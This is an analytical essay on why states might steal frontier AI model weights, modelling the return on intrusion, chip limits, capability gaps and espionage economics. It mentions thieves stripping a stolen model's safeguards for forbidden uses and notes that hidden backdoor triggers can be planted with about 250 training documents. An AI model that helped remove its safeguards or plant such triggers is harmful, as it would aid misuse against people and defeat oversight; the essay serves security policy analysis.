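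A thief could instead sell the weights to another state, which might pay $100 million or more. Banerjee doubts that they are worth that much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. That lag is at the short end of published estimates. The Singapore Consensus puts the usual lag at several months, and the November update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) puts it at less than a year. A buyer that can download a model nearly as good won't pay much for the stolen one, unless it has a skill that the open model lacks and the buyer badly wants.

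Banerjee also concludes that a thief would learn little from the weights about how to build better models, beyond the architecture. The thief might learn more if the developer had trained the model on its internal documents, because the thief could then question the model about them. A commenter on the post doubted that current models are trained on such secrets. But Banerjee points out that intruders who can reach the weights have probably already taken many of the company's research secrets.

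The other two motives are the most convincing for a state. One is to remove the safeguards and use the model for surveillance, weapons development or other things the provider forbids. The other is to get a model before its release, especially one that speeds up AI research. Banerjee imagines that OpenAI has an internal model, GPT-8, that makes its researchers five times as productive. A country that stole it could speed up its own research just as much and perhaps overtake the United States. Banerjee thinks a model that didn't help with research might be less worth stealing, partly because developers would tighten security after a theft and the thief might get only one chance.

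The five-fold figure is invented for the example, and a thief with fewer chips for experiments would probably gain less than OpenAI from the same model. But the motive applies to withheld models almost by definition, because customers can already use a released model in their research, as MiniMax's engineers did with Claude Code.

### Who has the chips to run it?

One clear advantage of access over theft is that the provider supplies the computers. A thief has to find its own, and most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of AI computing power since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including Chinese-made chips. China's own production won't close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

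Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates a total equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About a million of these are rented, mostly in Southeast Asia. Running stolen American weights on someone else's servers would be risky for a state, so the more relevant figure is the roughly 1.8 million inside China. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, and split them roughly evenly between research and serving around a billion users.

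That rules out a Chinese copy of ChatGPT for the whole world, but a state may not need one. Take a single site, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which is only 7% of the largest American site's. Let a "copy" be one stream of work at 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed that Epoch AI assumes users will accept. The number of copies running at once is then roughly

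$$N = \frac{C}{180} \times \frac{T}{35} \times \frac{e}{m}$$

where:

- $C$ is the stock of chips in H100-equivalents. Dividing by 180 converts it into racks of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s.
- $T$ is the number of tokens that one rack writes per second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates 400,000 for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, when each request contains 8,000 tokens. With 128,000 tokens, as in long tasks for AI agents, Epoch AI's worldwide total is about 40 times lower, which suggests 10,000 per rack.
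- $e$ is how much of their rated performance Huawei's chips deliver compared with Nvidia's. A half is a guess, since outsiders have few good tests.
- $m$ is how much more computing the stolen model needs per token than Kimi K2.6. Ten is also a guess. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI thinks is significantly larger.

For short requests, this gives

$$\frac{81{,}000}{180} \times \frac{400{,}000}{35} \times \frac{0.5}{10} \approx 257{,}000$$

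copies. For long tasks it gives about 6,400. All the chips inside China could run some 22 times as many, if China used them for nothing else. These numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

A different method gives a higher figure. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compared how many tokens OpenAI's models could write in a day with how many are needed to match a day of human work. It estimated that 480,000 H100-equivalents running GPT-5 could do the work of 7 million people, counting only tasks that AI can do. At the same ratio, Horinger could do the work of about 1.2 million. Epoch AI's range for OpenAI is 400,000 to 300 million workers, so the method is useful mainly as a check that the numbers above aren't wildly optimistic.

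Even 6,400 copies would be a lot for an intelligence agency or a research laboratory. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the leading AI developers at around 10,000, and the copies could work day and night. So a shortage of chips limits the commercial use of a stolen model much more than its use for hacking or research. But any chips used to run the stolen model are unavailable to Chinese developers for training their own.

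The shortage also means that theft can't replace everything a rival loses when a developer withholds a model. Lambert argues that Chinese companies use foreign APIs as a substitute for chips. A company that wanted a billion tokens of training data from Claude would need its own chips to generate them with a stolen copy.

### Can a thief build the next model?

Military history offers some reason to doubt it. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) examines why China had struggled to match American stealth fighters despite extensive cyber espionage, when Germany had quickly caught up with Britain's Dreadnought battleships before the First World War. The paper argues that weapons have since become far more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and tiny errors in any of them can cause it to fail.

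To use foreign technology, a country therefore needs laboratories, factories, skilled workers and accumulated knowledge, which the Gillis call absorptive capacity. The Soviet Union, for example, learned from the John Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers. But making them required computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any the Soviets had.

The other obstacle is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through experience and can't fully explain. An engineer with thirty years in manufacturing may see that one design will be easier to make than another without being able to say why. The Gillis quote Ashton Carter, a former American defence secretary, and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, an interview with Gady (2019), Mauro Gilli said that China had spent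 more than $20 billion on aircraft engines over the previous decade, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

China has made progress since then. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes photographs of aircraft from two new Chinese fighter programmes meant to outperform the American F-35. The Strategist's *Rising dragon, slumbering Sam* (2025) reports an American estimate that China builds 120 of its J-20 stealth fighters a year. The article's prediction that China wouldn't erode the American lead "any time soon" now looks less secure, although prototypes and production figures don't show that the aircraft are as good as American ones. The Gillis argued that imitation would take a long time and a lot of domestic expertise, not that it was impossible.

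Their argument applies poorly to running a stolen model. Although building an aircraft from a stolen design is hard, model weights are already the finished product, and a copy works as well as the original. The thief needs engineers who can run very large models efficiently, but Chinese developers already do this with their own models. Chips are the closest thing to the Soviet milling machines, since they don't come with the weights. But a milling machine that isn't accurate enough can't make even one quiet propeller, while a country with too few chips can still run thousands of copies.

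Building a successor takes more than the weights, which don't include the training data, the code, the records of failed experiments or the judgement of the people who ran the training. A thief who has none of these is left with a model that will fall behind as its developer trains new ones. Further training can extend the stolen model's useful life, but that also takes chips and skill.

The comparison with fighters probably understates how useful theft is. Toner points out that an algorithmic secret may fit in a sentence, which suggests that some of the missing knowledge is easy to write down and therefore to steal. Chinese developers also have much of the absorptive capacity already, since they train models not far behind the American ones. And a stolen model, unlike a stolen blueprint, can help its new owners with their research.

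### Theft while the model is on sale

A state therefore has reasons to steal a model it can already use as a customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thieves would also escape the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that give developers a reason to deploy their models safely.

Closing access adds to these reasons for stealing the weights, because theft becomes the main way to get the model's capabilities. It adds more if access was serving the state well. A company that used the model for routine programming loses most of what it wanted, while a hacking group that kept running into safeguards and losing its accounts loses less, because it already had good reason to want the weights.

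## How does closing access change the return on intrusion?

The calculation below shows how much closing access can add to a state's reasons to steal a model. The numbers are invented, since nobody outside an intelligence service has the real ones, but they illustrate which quantities matter and how much.

### The formula

The return on intrusion, $R$, is what a state expects to gain by trying to steal a model:

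$$R = p(S - A) - C - L$$

where:

- $S$ is the value of the stolen model to the state.
- $A$ is the value of its next-best alternative, the most useful thing it can have without theft.
- $p$ is the chance that the attempt succeeds.
- $C$ is the cost of the attempt, such as hackers' time or an insider's bribe.
- $L$ is the expected penalty, meaning the damage that exposure would do multiplied by the chance of exposure.

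The formula subtracts $A$ because the state has the alternative whether or not it steals. If its own model is three-quarters as useful as the foreign one, theft adds only the remaining quarter of the foreign model's usefulness.

Withholding the model lowers $A$. If nothing else changes, the return rises by

$$\Delta R = p\,(A_{\text{open}} - A_{\text{closed}})$$

which is the chance of success times the value of the lost channel. It can't rise by more than that unless something else in the formula changes too. When theft is unlikely to succeed, the rise is therefore small. Losing a channel worth 25 adds 2.5 to the return if one attempt in ten succeeds, but only 0.25 if one in a hundred does.

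A state that loses access to a foreign model loses only the value that model offered over its next best option. If the foreign model was worth 75 to the state, and it can download an open-weight model worth 70, it has lost 5.

Suppose the stolen model would be worth 100, and the state's alternative is worth 75 while the model is on sale and 50 once the developer withholds it. The chance of success is 10%, and $C + L = 3$.

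| Case | $A$ | $p$ | Gross gain, $p(S-A)$ | Return, $R$ | Rival's expected total, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On sale | 75 | 0.10 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 77.5 |
| Withheld | 50 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 55.0 |
| Withheld and harder to steal | 50 | 0.05 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 52.5 |

While the model is on sale, an attempt to steal it costs more than it is likely to bring in. Withholding the model doubles the gross gain from 2.5 to 5, which makes an attempt worthwhile. But if withholding also halves the chance of success, perhaps because fewer people and computers handle the model, the gross gain stays at 2.5 and the state has no more reason to try than before.

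Closing access changes the state's decision to attempt an intrusion only if the costs lie between 2.5 and 5. Withholding therefore looks decisive when the costs are set at 3. With costs of 1, the state would try whether access was open or closed, and with costs of 8 it would not try at all.

They may well lie below that range. Whitney and Gaisford (1999), in *An Inquiry Into the Rationale for Economic Espionage*, conclude from a model of international trade that a spying country typically gains even when its target runs counter-espionage operations. If that holds for AI, a capable state is probably already trying to steal leading models, and withholding one would make a successful theft more rewarding without changing the state's decision to try.

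### A stronger motive and a weaker rival

A higher return on theft doesn't mean that the rival is better off. Its expected total, before costs, is the alternative plus the gross gain:

$$A + p(S - A)$$

In the example, the rival's expected payoff before costs falls from 77.5 to 55. The rival loses 25 for certain and has only a one-in-ten chance of recovering it through theft, so it is 22.5 worse off. Including costs changes the loss only slightly, to 23. While the model is on sale, the rival doesn't attempt theft and has 75. Once the developer withholds the model, the rival attempts theft and expects 52.

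A developer that mainly wants to keep the rival behind could therefore withhold the model and accept the extra intrusion attempts. The choice is harder for a developer that mainly fears a stolen copy, because the expected total is an average. The rival is left with 50 nine times out of ten, but one time in ten it gets the full 100, which it could never have had as a customer.

During the Cold War, Western countries coordinated their export controls on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a history of those controls, describes how the Soviet Union got around them through smuggling, espionage and shipments via third countries. The Soviet Union still fell behind, but the history doesn't attribute this to an inability to obtain key technologies. The case shows that a country can profit from theft while falling further behind, but it suggests that the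 controls contributed little to the gap.

East Germany similarly gained from industrial espionage against West Germany, but its economy was still less productive at the end. Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson studied this espionage, and a summary by the Washington think tank ITIF (2022) reports that the productivity gap between the two countries would have been wider without it.

The victim's losses are a poor guide to $S$. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly disclosed cases of espionage against American firms, 80% of which benefited China. Within five years of a successful theft, the targeted firm's revenue and research spending were about 40% lower. Firms that spies targeted without success showed no such fall, which suggests the theft caused it. Yet Chinese exporters didn't visibly gain market share in the affected industries,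 and worldwide exports in those industries fell by 10%.

Export figures would leave out military uses and sales inside China, so the thieves may have gained more than those figures suggest. A developer can also lose a great deal from a theft that does little for the thief, so the rival's expected total doesn't measure how much the developer should fear theft.

### When the spy can try harder

The formula treats $p$ as fixed, although a state can raise it by assigning more hackers or recruiting more insiders. Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus (2022), in *Eavesdropping and Innovation*, model a spy that chooses how much effort to make. One firm researches a breakthrough that it can't patent. A second firm can't make the breakthrough, but could turn it into a product if it learned what the first had found. Before the research begins, the second firm decides how much to spend on infiltrating the first.

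If $\mu$ is the chance of getting in, $W$ is the expected value of getting in, and $c(\mu)$ is the cost, the spy maximises

$$\mu W - c(\mu)$$

Each further increase in $\mu$ costs the spy more than the last, and the spy stops when the next increase would cost more than it brings in. A larger prize leads the spy to choose a higher $\mu$.

Suppose the cost in the earlier example is $125p^2$ and there is no penalty. With a prize of 25, the state's best choice is $p = 0.10$, which costs 1.25 and leaves a return of 1.25. When the developer withholds the model and the prize doubles to 50, the best choice is $p = 0.20$, which costs 5 and leaves a return of 5. The chance of a theft doubles, and the return rises by 3.75, compared with 2.5 under the formula with a fixed $p$.

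The rise always lies between the value of the lost channel times the old $p$ and that value times the new $p$, here between 2.5 and 5. How far $p$ moves depends on how quickly extra effort becomes expensive. A state that already has its best people working on the target may have little left to add.

Chen and his co-authors also cover detection. With probability $q$ the victim notices the break-in, and the spy then gets nothing and pays a penalty $D$. The expected payoff becomes

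$$(1-q)\mu W - c(\mu) - qD\mu$$

This is close to the formula for $R$. The chance of getting in unnoticed, $(1-q)\mu$, corresponds to $p$, the prize $W$ corresponds to $S - A$, and $qD\mu$ corresponds to $L$. Detection helps the victim by denying the intruder the prize and by triggering the penalty. For model weights, detection denies the prize only if it happens before the intruder has copied the file out. Later detection still triggers the penalty.

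Chen and colleagues vary the market reward for the finished product, and in their model a larger reward always leads to more spying. The model doesn't directly test the effect of closing access. Its second firm has no lawful alternative, so $A$ is zero throughout.

Victims can also react. A firm that expects to be spied on gives up on uncertain research sooner, because it would have to compete for the reward. Chen (2016), in *Cross-Country Economic Espionage and Investment in Research and Development*, finds in a two-country model that espionage reduces cost-cutting research by both firms, including the thief. The fall in research spending that Kao and Tadepalli measured is consistent with the model's result for the victim. If the same happened in AI, frequent theft would eventually leave less worth stealing, but that would take years, and we can infer little from it about any one model.

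Grabiszewski and Minor (2019), in *Economic Espionage*, show that stronger counter-espionage may increase domestic research and reduce foreign stealing, as intended, or it may reduce research and increase stealing. A developer that spends more on protection may therefore not face fewer attempts.

Po-Lu Chen also discusses sales bans as a way to deter espionage. A ban could deter a company that wants to export a product made with stolen technology, but not an intelligence agency that runs a stolen model on its own computers and sells nothing.

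### Why a scarce model may be worth more

So far $S$ has stayed at 100 whether or not the model is on sale. It may rise when the developer withholds the model, because few others then have the same capability.

When anyone can buy a model that is good at finding software flaws, the people who maintain software can use it to find and fix flaws in their own code. Once almost nobody has the model, a thief can use it to find flaws that most of its victims can't. If this raises $S$ from 100 to 120, the gross gain from theft is 7, compared with 5 if only $A$ had fallen and 2.5 while the model was on sale. The rival's expected total is 57, still far below the 77.5 it could expect before access closed.

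*Keeping Secrets* (Henry and Ruiz-Aliseda, 2016) assumes that a secret is worth less the more people hold it, which is reasonable for hacking tools. It finds that the original holder can do very well even when the secret's protection looks weak. Chen and colleagues attribute this to outsiders who expect the secret to get out eventually and would rather wait than pay for spying. A state that expects a withheld model to go on sale within months has a similar reason to wait.

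A stolen model gives a thief less of an advantage if the developer has shared it with the companies that maintain important software, even when the public has no access. Those companies can use the model to fix many flaws before the thief finds them.

The other reason is that outsiders can't test a withheld model to find out what it does. Andrew Lohn, who leads a team studying AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made this argument in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), his testimony to a congressional commission on 30 April 2026. He said that China's motives to steal AI had been limited until recently, but that this was changing, partly because leading models had begun to offer a tactical advantage in hacking. Withholding Claude Mythos Preview added another motive, he said, because China couldn't try the model and would have to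 steal it to learn what it could do.

Knowing what a rival's best model can do is valuable in itself. A government can use the knowledge to decide which of its own systems to protect first and how much to spend on catching up. While the model is on sale, the government can get this knowledge for the price of a subscription.

Lohn slightly overstates the case by treating theft as the only way to learn what a closed model can do. The developer may publish test results, and its partners may talk about the model. A spy could also steal a partner's password or an internal evaluation report, both much smaller than several terabytes of weights. Wanting to know what a model can do is therefore a better reason for these minor thefts than for stealing the weights.

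Customers lose the chance to test a model when access closes, so the fall in $A$ may already account for it. If so, adding it to $S$ as well would count it twice.

Lohn mentions another target for theft, the backlog of thousands of unfixed software flaws that AI companies have found with their models. A thief could use that list without running the model. Withholding the model makes the list more valuable too, because it is worth most when outsiders lack a tool good enough to find the same flaws.

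### Does using a model make theft more likely?

If access and theft are substitutes, as assumed so far, a state with more of one wants less of the other. But they could also be complements. A state that uses a model learns whether the model is worth stealing, and without that knowledge it may hesitate to commit scarce hackers to the theft.

The testing that Lohn describes can raise or lower the return on intrusion, depending on what the rival expects. Suppose the rival thinks that a model it has never tried is equally likely to be worth 150 or 50. The rival's alternative is worth 50, and $p$ and the costs are still 0.10 and 3. This example leaves out every other benefit of access to isolate the effect of information.

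If the rival can't test the model, it goes by the average value of 100. Its expected return is $0.10 \times 50 - 3 = 2$, so it always attempts the theft. If it can test the model first, it attempts the theft only when the model is worth 150, which halves the number of attempts and gives each one an expected return of 7.

Now suppose the rival expects less and thinks the model is equally likely to be worth 100 or 50. At the average value of 75, the expected return on trying to steal it is $0.10 \times 25 - 3 = -0.5$, so a rival that can't test the model won't try. A rival that can test it will find half the time that it is worth 100 and will then try to steal it, for an expected return of 2, so access leads to attempts that wouldn't otherwise happen.

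Secrecy protects a model from theft when rivals think it is probably ordinary, but makes it a more likely target when they think it is probably exceptional. A developer that announces that its model is too dangerous to sell gives rivals a strong reason to think it exceptional. Saying nothing avoids this, at least until rivals learn about the model some other way.

### Do states spy more when they lose access?

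The closest evidence comes from research on export sanctions, which also cut off lawful access to technology. Yoo and Lee (2026), in *An Unexpected Link between Export Sanctions and Cyberespionage*, analyzed more than 700,000 yearly observations of country pairs from 2001 to 2020. A country under export sanctions carried out about 153% more recorded cyberespionage against the country that imposed them, after controlling for rivalry, armed conflict, cyber capability and other factors.

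The estimate is imprecise, and given its standard error, the true figure could plausibly be from about 1.2 to 5.4 times as many incidents. In a second dataset, which runs to 2024 and includes thieves who weren't working for a state, the figure is roughly double. Strategic rivalry matters far more and is associated with about 140 times as many incidents in the main estimate.

The sanctions may not have caused the spying, because countries impose sanctions on countries they distrust, and those are also the countries most likely to spy on them. Yoo and Lee try to correct for this by first predicting which countries would face sanctions, using earlier sanctions, trade and voting at the United Nations. That works only if these factors affect spying solely through sanctions, but countries that vote against each other may spy on each other for the same reasons. The main comparison is also largely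 between different pairs of countries. Comparing the same pair before and after sanctions would be more convincing. The data include only operations that somebody discovered and disclosed.

The case studies also suggest that restricting access may encourage theft. North Korean cyberespionage was rare until 2012. In 2013 the United Nations tightened its controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, and over the next three years North Korean hackers stole blueprints of the F-15 fighter and internal documents about nuclear power plants. The timing is consistent with this explanation, although North Korea's hackers may simply have become more skilled.

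The Chinese case is less persuasive. Yoo and Lee link the theft of data on the F-35 fighter, among other things, to American controls tightened in 2007. But the United States wouldn't have sold China the F-35 under the old rules either, so $A$ hadn't changed for that aircraft. Recorded Chinese cyberespionage against the United States dropped sharply in 2016, after Barack Obama and Xi Jinping had agreed not to support the theft of commercial secrets. Either the agreement changed China's behaviour or, as sceptics suspect, the hackers got better at hiding, and neither explanation has much to do with access.

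Those who lose access may also turn to grey channels instead of break-ins. Brazil (2025), in *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition*, reports that American technology controls have led to renewed smuggling and to diversion, in which the buyer lies about who will use the goods. These methods work for chips because the manufacturer has thousands of lawful customers whom a smuggler can imitate or bribe, whereas a withheld model has few or none. A company that wanted to distil the withheld model would most likely turn to the best model still on sale, which is what $A$ stands for once access closes.

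*Who spies on whom?* (William Akoto, American University, 2024) describes research that found economic cyberespionage is more common between countries of similar capability. The formula might seem to imply instead that the least advanced countries spy the most, since their alternatives are the worst. A likely reason for the finding is that countries of similar capability can use what they steal. A country without the chips or engineers to run a large model has a low $S$ as well as a low $A$, so closing access may change very little for it.

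### Who loses access, and who does the stealing?

The formula also treats the rival as one decision-maker. In practice, companies do most of the distilling and intelligence services do most of the breaking in. When a developer closes its API, MiniMax's engineers lose access to a model they were using every day, but they can't order a hacking unit to steal it.

Effort would shift from access to intrusion only if a company persuaded the state that the model was worth stealing. The state would then have to share the stolen copy, at the risk that someone in the company would reveal the theft. If the state kept the weights for its own agencies, the company would still be without the model, and that loss would have little effect on the state's decision to steal it.

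Tromblay (2025) doubts that companies and state hackers are so clearly separate. The ITIF report *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* describes Chinese espionage as a system in which Beijing coordinates cyber, human and corporate channels. Even if that is right about the overall aims, a hacking unit won't necessarily change its plans when a company loses an API account. But state hackers can be customers too. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who used Anthropic's models in a series of attacks on real victims. A group like that may both lose access and be able to break in.

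A state might instead buy the weights from independent hackers, in which case closing access may not increase the hackers' incentive. In a variant of the model by Chen and colleagues, a hacker offers a stolen secret to both the rival and its owner, and the higher bidder gets it for the most the lower bidder would have paid. If the rival values the secret more, it pays what the owner would have paid to keep it safe, so a further rise in the rival's demand doesn't change the price. This assumes that the hacker sells only once, which is optimistic for a file that anyone can copy.

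Intelligence services also have limited staff, so they have to choose between targets. A service that can run two operations at a time might expect to gain 4 from a chip designer, 3 from an engine maker and 2.5 from an AI developer whose model is on sale. If the developer withholds the model and the expected gain from stealing it rises to 5, the service drops the engine maker and targets the developer instead. It still runs only two operations, so a study of AI companies alone would overstate the overall increase in espionage.

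Staff limits may matter less in future. Lohn warned that AI could let China pursue more targets at once, but noted that this was still more hypothetical than real in April 2026. A service that could go after every worthwhile target would no longer need to drop the engine maker.

Closing access matters least where access was already poor. Suppose that bans and safeguards had kept $A$ at 55 while the model was on sale. The gross gain from theft would already have been 4.5, above the costs of 3, so the state would have attempted it anyway. Withholding the model raises the gain only to 5.

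China is partly in this position, since American developers and its own government both restrict access. Lohn calls Chinese incentives to steal American AI "mixed" for this and other reasons. Chinese companies compete mainly by offering cheap models that are good enough for most uses, so they have less need for the best one. The Chinese government may also fear that a foreign model contains hidden triggers, which researchers have shown can be planted with as few as 250 documents in the training data. That fear applies to stolen models as well as rented ones, so it lowers both $S$ and $A$.

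Closing access would be a real loss for Chinese companies that relied on the grey market. It would make almost no difference to the Chinese state's most secret work, which the state would be very unlikely to send to an American company anyway.

The largest fall in $A$ would come in countries whose governments and companies can buy American models freely, including America's allies. Allies do spy on each other's industries. Kao and Tadepalli note that worries about France were an early motive for the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. But an ally has far more to lose if caught, so $L$ may be high enough to offset everything it loses as a customer.

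## How does the size of the capability gap change the return?

A stolen model gives a rival an advantage only until the rival builds one as good. The return on intrusion therefore depends on how far behind the rival is and how long the theft takes. The calculation so far leaves out both factors because it treats the thief's gain, $S - A$, as a single sum.

### Months of use

Suppose a state starts its operation on the day the developer finishes the model. If the theft succeeds, its benefit is roughly

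$$B = v \times (G - T)$$

where:

- $v$ is the monthly advantage, meaning how much more the stolen model is worth each month than the state's next-best alternative.
- $G$ is the capability gap, the number of months until the rival could match the model anyway.
- $T$ is the number of months the theft takes, including the time needed to get the copy running.

If $T$ is longer than $G$, the benefit is zero. $B$ replaces $S - A$, so the return is now $pB - C - L$.

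Suppose a state is 7 months behind the developer and needs 4 months to steal the model, which leaves it 3 months of benefit. If the developer then withholds the model, and the state falls 12 months behind because it can no longer distill from it, the same operation leaves 8 months of benefit. The gap grows by 71% but the benefit grows by 167%, because the operation takes 4 months in both cases. If a month of use is worth 10, the chance of success is one in ten and the operation costs 3, the expected return rises from 0 to 5.

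| Length of the operation | Months of benefit, 7-month gap | Months of benefit, 12-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 11 |
| 4 months | 3 | 8 |
| 8 months | 0 | 4 |
| 12 months | 0 | 0 |

A state with an insider already in place might need only a month to steal the model, and would have a good reason to do so at either gap. A state that needs eight months would gain nothing from the theft unless the gap widened.

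The formula assumes that the monthly advantage stays constant, which is unlikely, since the rival's own models keep improving. When the copy starts working it is $G - T$ months ahead of the rival's best model, and that lead then shrinks to nothing. If each month of lead adds $k$ to the monthly advantage, the benefit is

$$B = \frac{k}{2}(G - T)^2$$

which is $4.5k$ for the 7-month gap and $32k$ for the 12-month gap. The wider gap now makes the theft seven times as valuable, so the simple formula probably understates how much the gap matters.

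The example also assumes that $v$ is the same whether or not the model is on sale, but a state that can no longer buy access to the model gains more from each month with a stolen copy. If withholding the model raises $v$ from 5 to 10 and lengthens the gap to 12 months, the benefit rises from 15 to 80.

The return also depends on two other assumptions. The first is that the state knows when the model is finished. If it finds out two months late, it loses two months of benefit. The second is that the benefit ends when the rival catches up, which isn't true if the state has used the stolen model for research in the meantime.

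### How far behind is China?

The 7-month gap in the example is Epoch AI's average for how far Chinese models have trailed American ones since 2023. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to reach each American score.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), got a similar result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it put about 8 months behind. CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. It gives each model a capability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $\delta$, and assumes that the chance of solving the task is

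$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

It then finds the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only two months behind. CAISI's figure is more believable because CAISI chose its tests in advance and some of them aren't public, so developers can't train for them.

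An average of this kind hides large differences between skills. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, the best American model in its evaluation:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| University mathematics contest for school pupils (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
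| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the challenges, but that can't explain such a large difference. A spy agency that wants a model for hacking therefore faces a wider gap than the 8-month average, while a company that wants help with mathematics may face no gap.

Assessments of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 also differed by task. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its front-end coding results. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly less capable at hacking than the newest American models.

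Some estimates are much smaller because they measure scores instead of time. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March 2026 (Business Today, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3%, according to the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

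A gap of a few per cent can still represent several months of progress. The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on Epoch AI's index in the first months of 2026. That is about 5% of GPT-5's score of 150, and Epoch AI equates it to a lag of four months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that gives the same lag for Chinese open-weight models. The gap may therefore have narrowed in 2026, but these figures compare open models with closed ones, while Epoch AI's longer average compares Chinese models with American ones.

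All these estimates compare released models. A withheld American model is further ahead of the Chinese models on the market than any of them suggests, and nobody outside the developer can measure by how much. But China's developers have unreleased models too. If $g$ is the published gap, $h_L$ is how long the leader keeps a model before releasing it, and $h_R$ is how long the rival does, the gap between the dates on which they finish equally good models is

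$$G = g + h_L - h_R$$

If the published gap is 7 months, and the leader waits 4 months to release a finished model while its rival waits 1, the true gap is 10 months. If both wait equally long, the published gap is right. Chinese developers probably release their models sooner after finishing them, since they depend on wide use to compete, but there is little public evidence about this. If a developer never releases a model, there is no published gap to start from.

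### Would losing distillation widen the gap?

If Chinese developers learn mainly from American models' answers, their lag should be fairly steady, because they can't collect answers until a model goes on sale and then need some months to train on them. If that is the main reason for the lag, withholding the best models would leave Chinese developers further behind.

The lag would also stay steady if developers in both countries were improving at the same rate. Methods take time to spread from American companies through published research and departing staff. A shortage of chips could keep Chinese developers behind no matter how much they distilled. A range of 4 to 14 months also isn't very steady.

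DeepSeek's uneven scores don't settle the question. Distillers may get fewer useful examples of hacking than of mathematics, because American models refuse harmful hacking requests. But DeepSeek may also have put more effort into the well-known tests, many of which are mathematical.

The most direct evidence is in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One source said this was partly because American developers had become better at blocking distillation, and that new American limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027.

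This is evidence that distillation affects at least one company's schedule, but it comes from one person and doesn't separate the delay caused by losing access to answers from other delays. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. If so, Z.AI's own engineering can make up for some of what it loses.

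Computing power may matter more. The Business Times also reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses its overseas chips entirely. A developer's lag is shortest just after a release and grows until the next one, so an interval of a year would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag and six to its longest, if each new model starts out as far behind as before. Other Chinese developers may also release models between Moonshot's.

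Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could lag by up to nine months and blames both chip controls and the crackdown on distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes the two restrictions as happening together. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which restriction was responsible.

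A 12-month gap is possible, since there have been longer ones, but withholding one model would probably not cause it, because Chinese companies could still distill the models on sale. Even a modest increase in the gap would make theft more valuable, though. If the gap grew from 7 months to 9, an operation that took 4 months would bring 5 months of benefit instead of 3.

### Stealing a model before its release

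*The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) argues that a developer's internal models are the most important target. These include future products still in testing and models that the company keeps for its own use. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, for instance, it already had another model that could win a gold medal in the most prestigious mathematics contest, and it didn't plan to release that model for months. Delaney and Acharya argue that a state which waits for a model's release before stealing it remains a "fast follower", and that to reach the frontier, it has to steal the model as soon as the developer has trained it.

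The formula supports the first half of this claim. Suppose the developer keeps a model for three months before releasing it, and the rival would match it seven months after release. A theft that takes four months gives the rival three months of benefit if it begins on release day, and six if it begins when the developer finishes the model.

Stealing an internal model wouldn't quite bring the rival level with the developer. By the end of a four-month operation, the model is four months old and the developer has probably trained something better, so the rival's lag has fallen from ten months to four. To stay that close, the rival would have to keep stealing new models or use the first one to speed up its own work.

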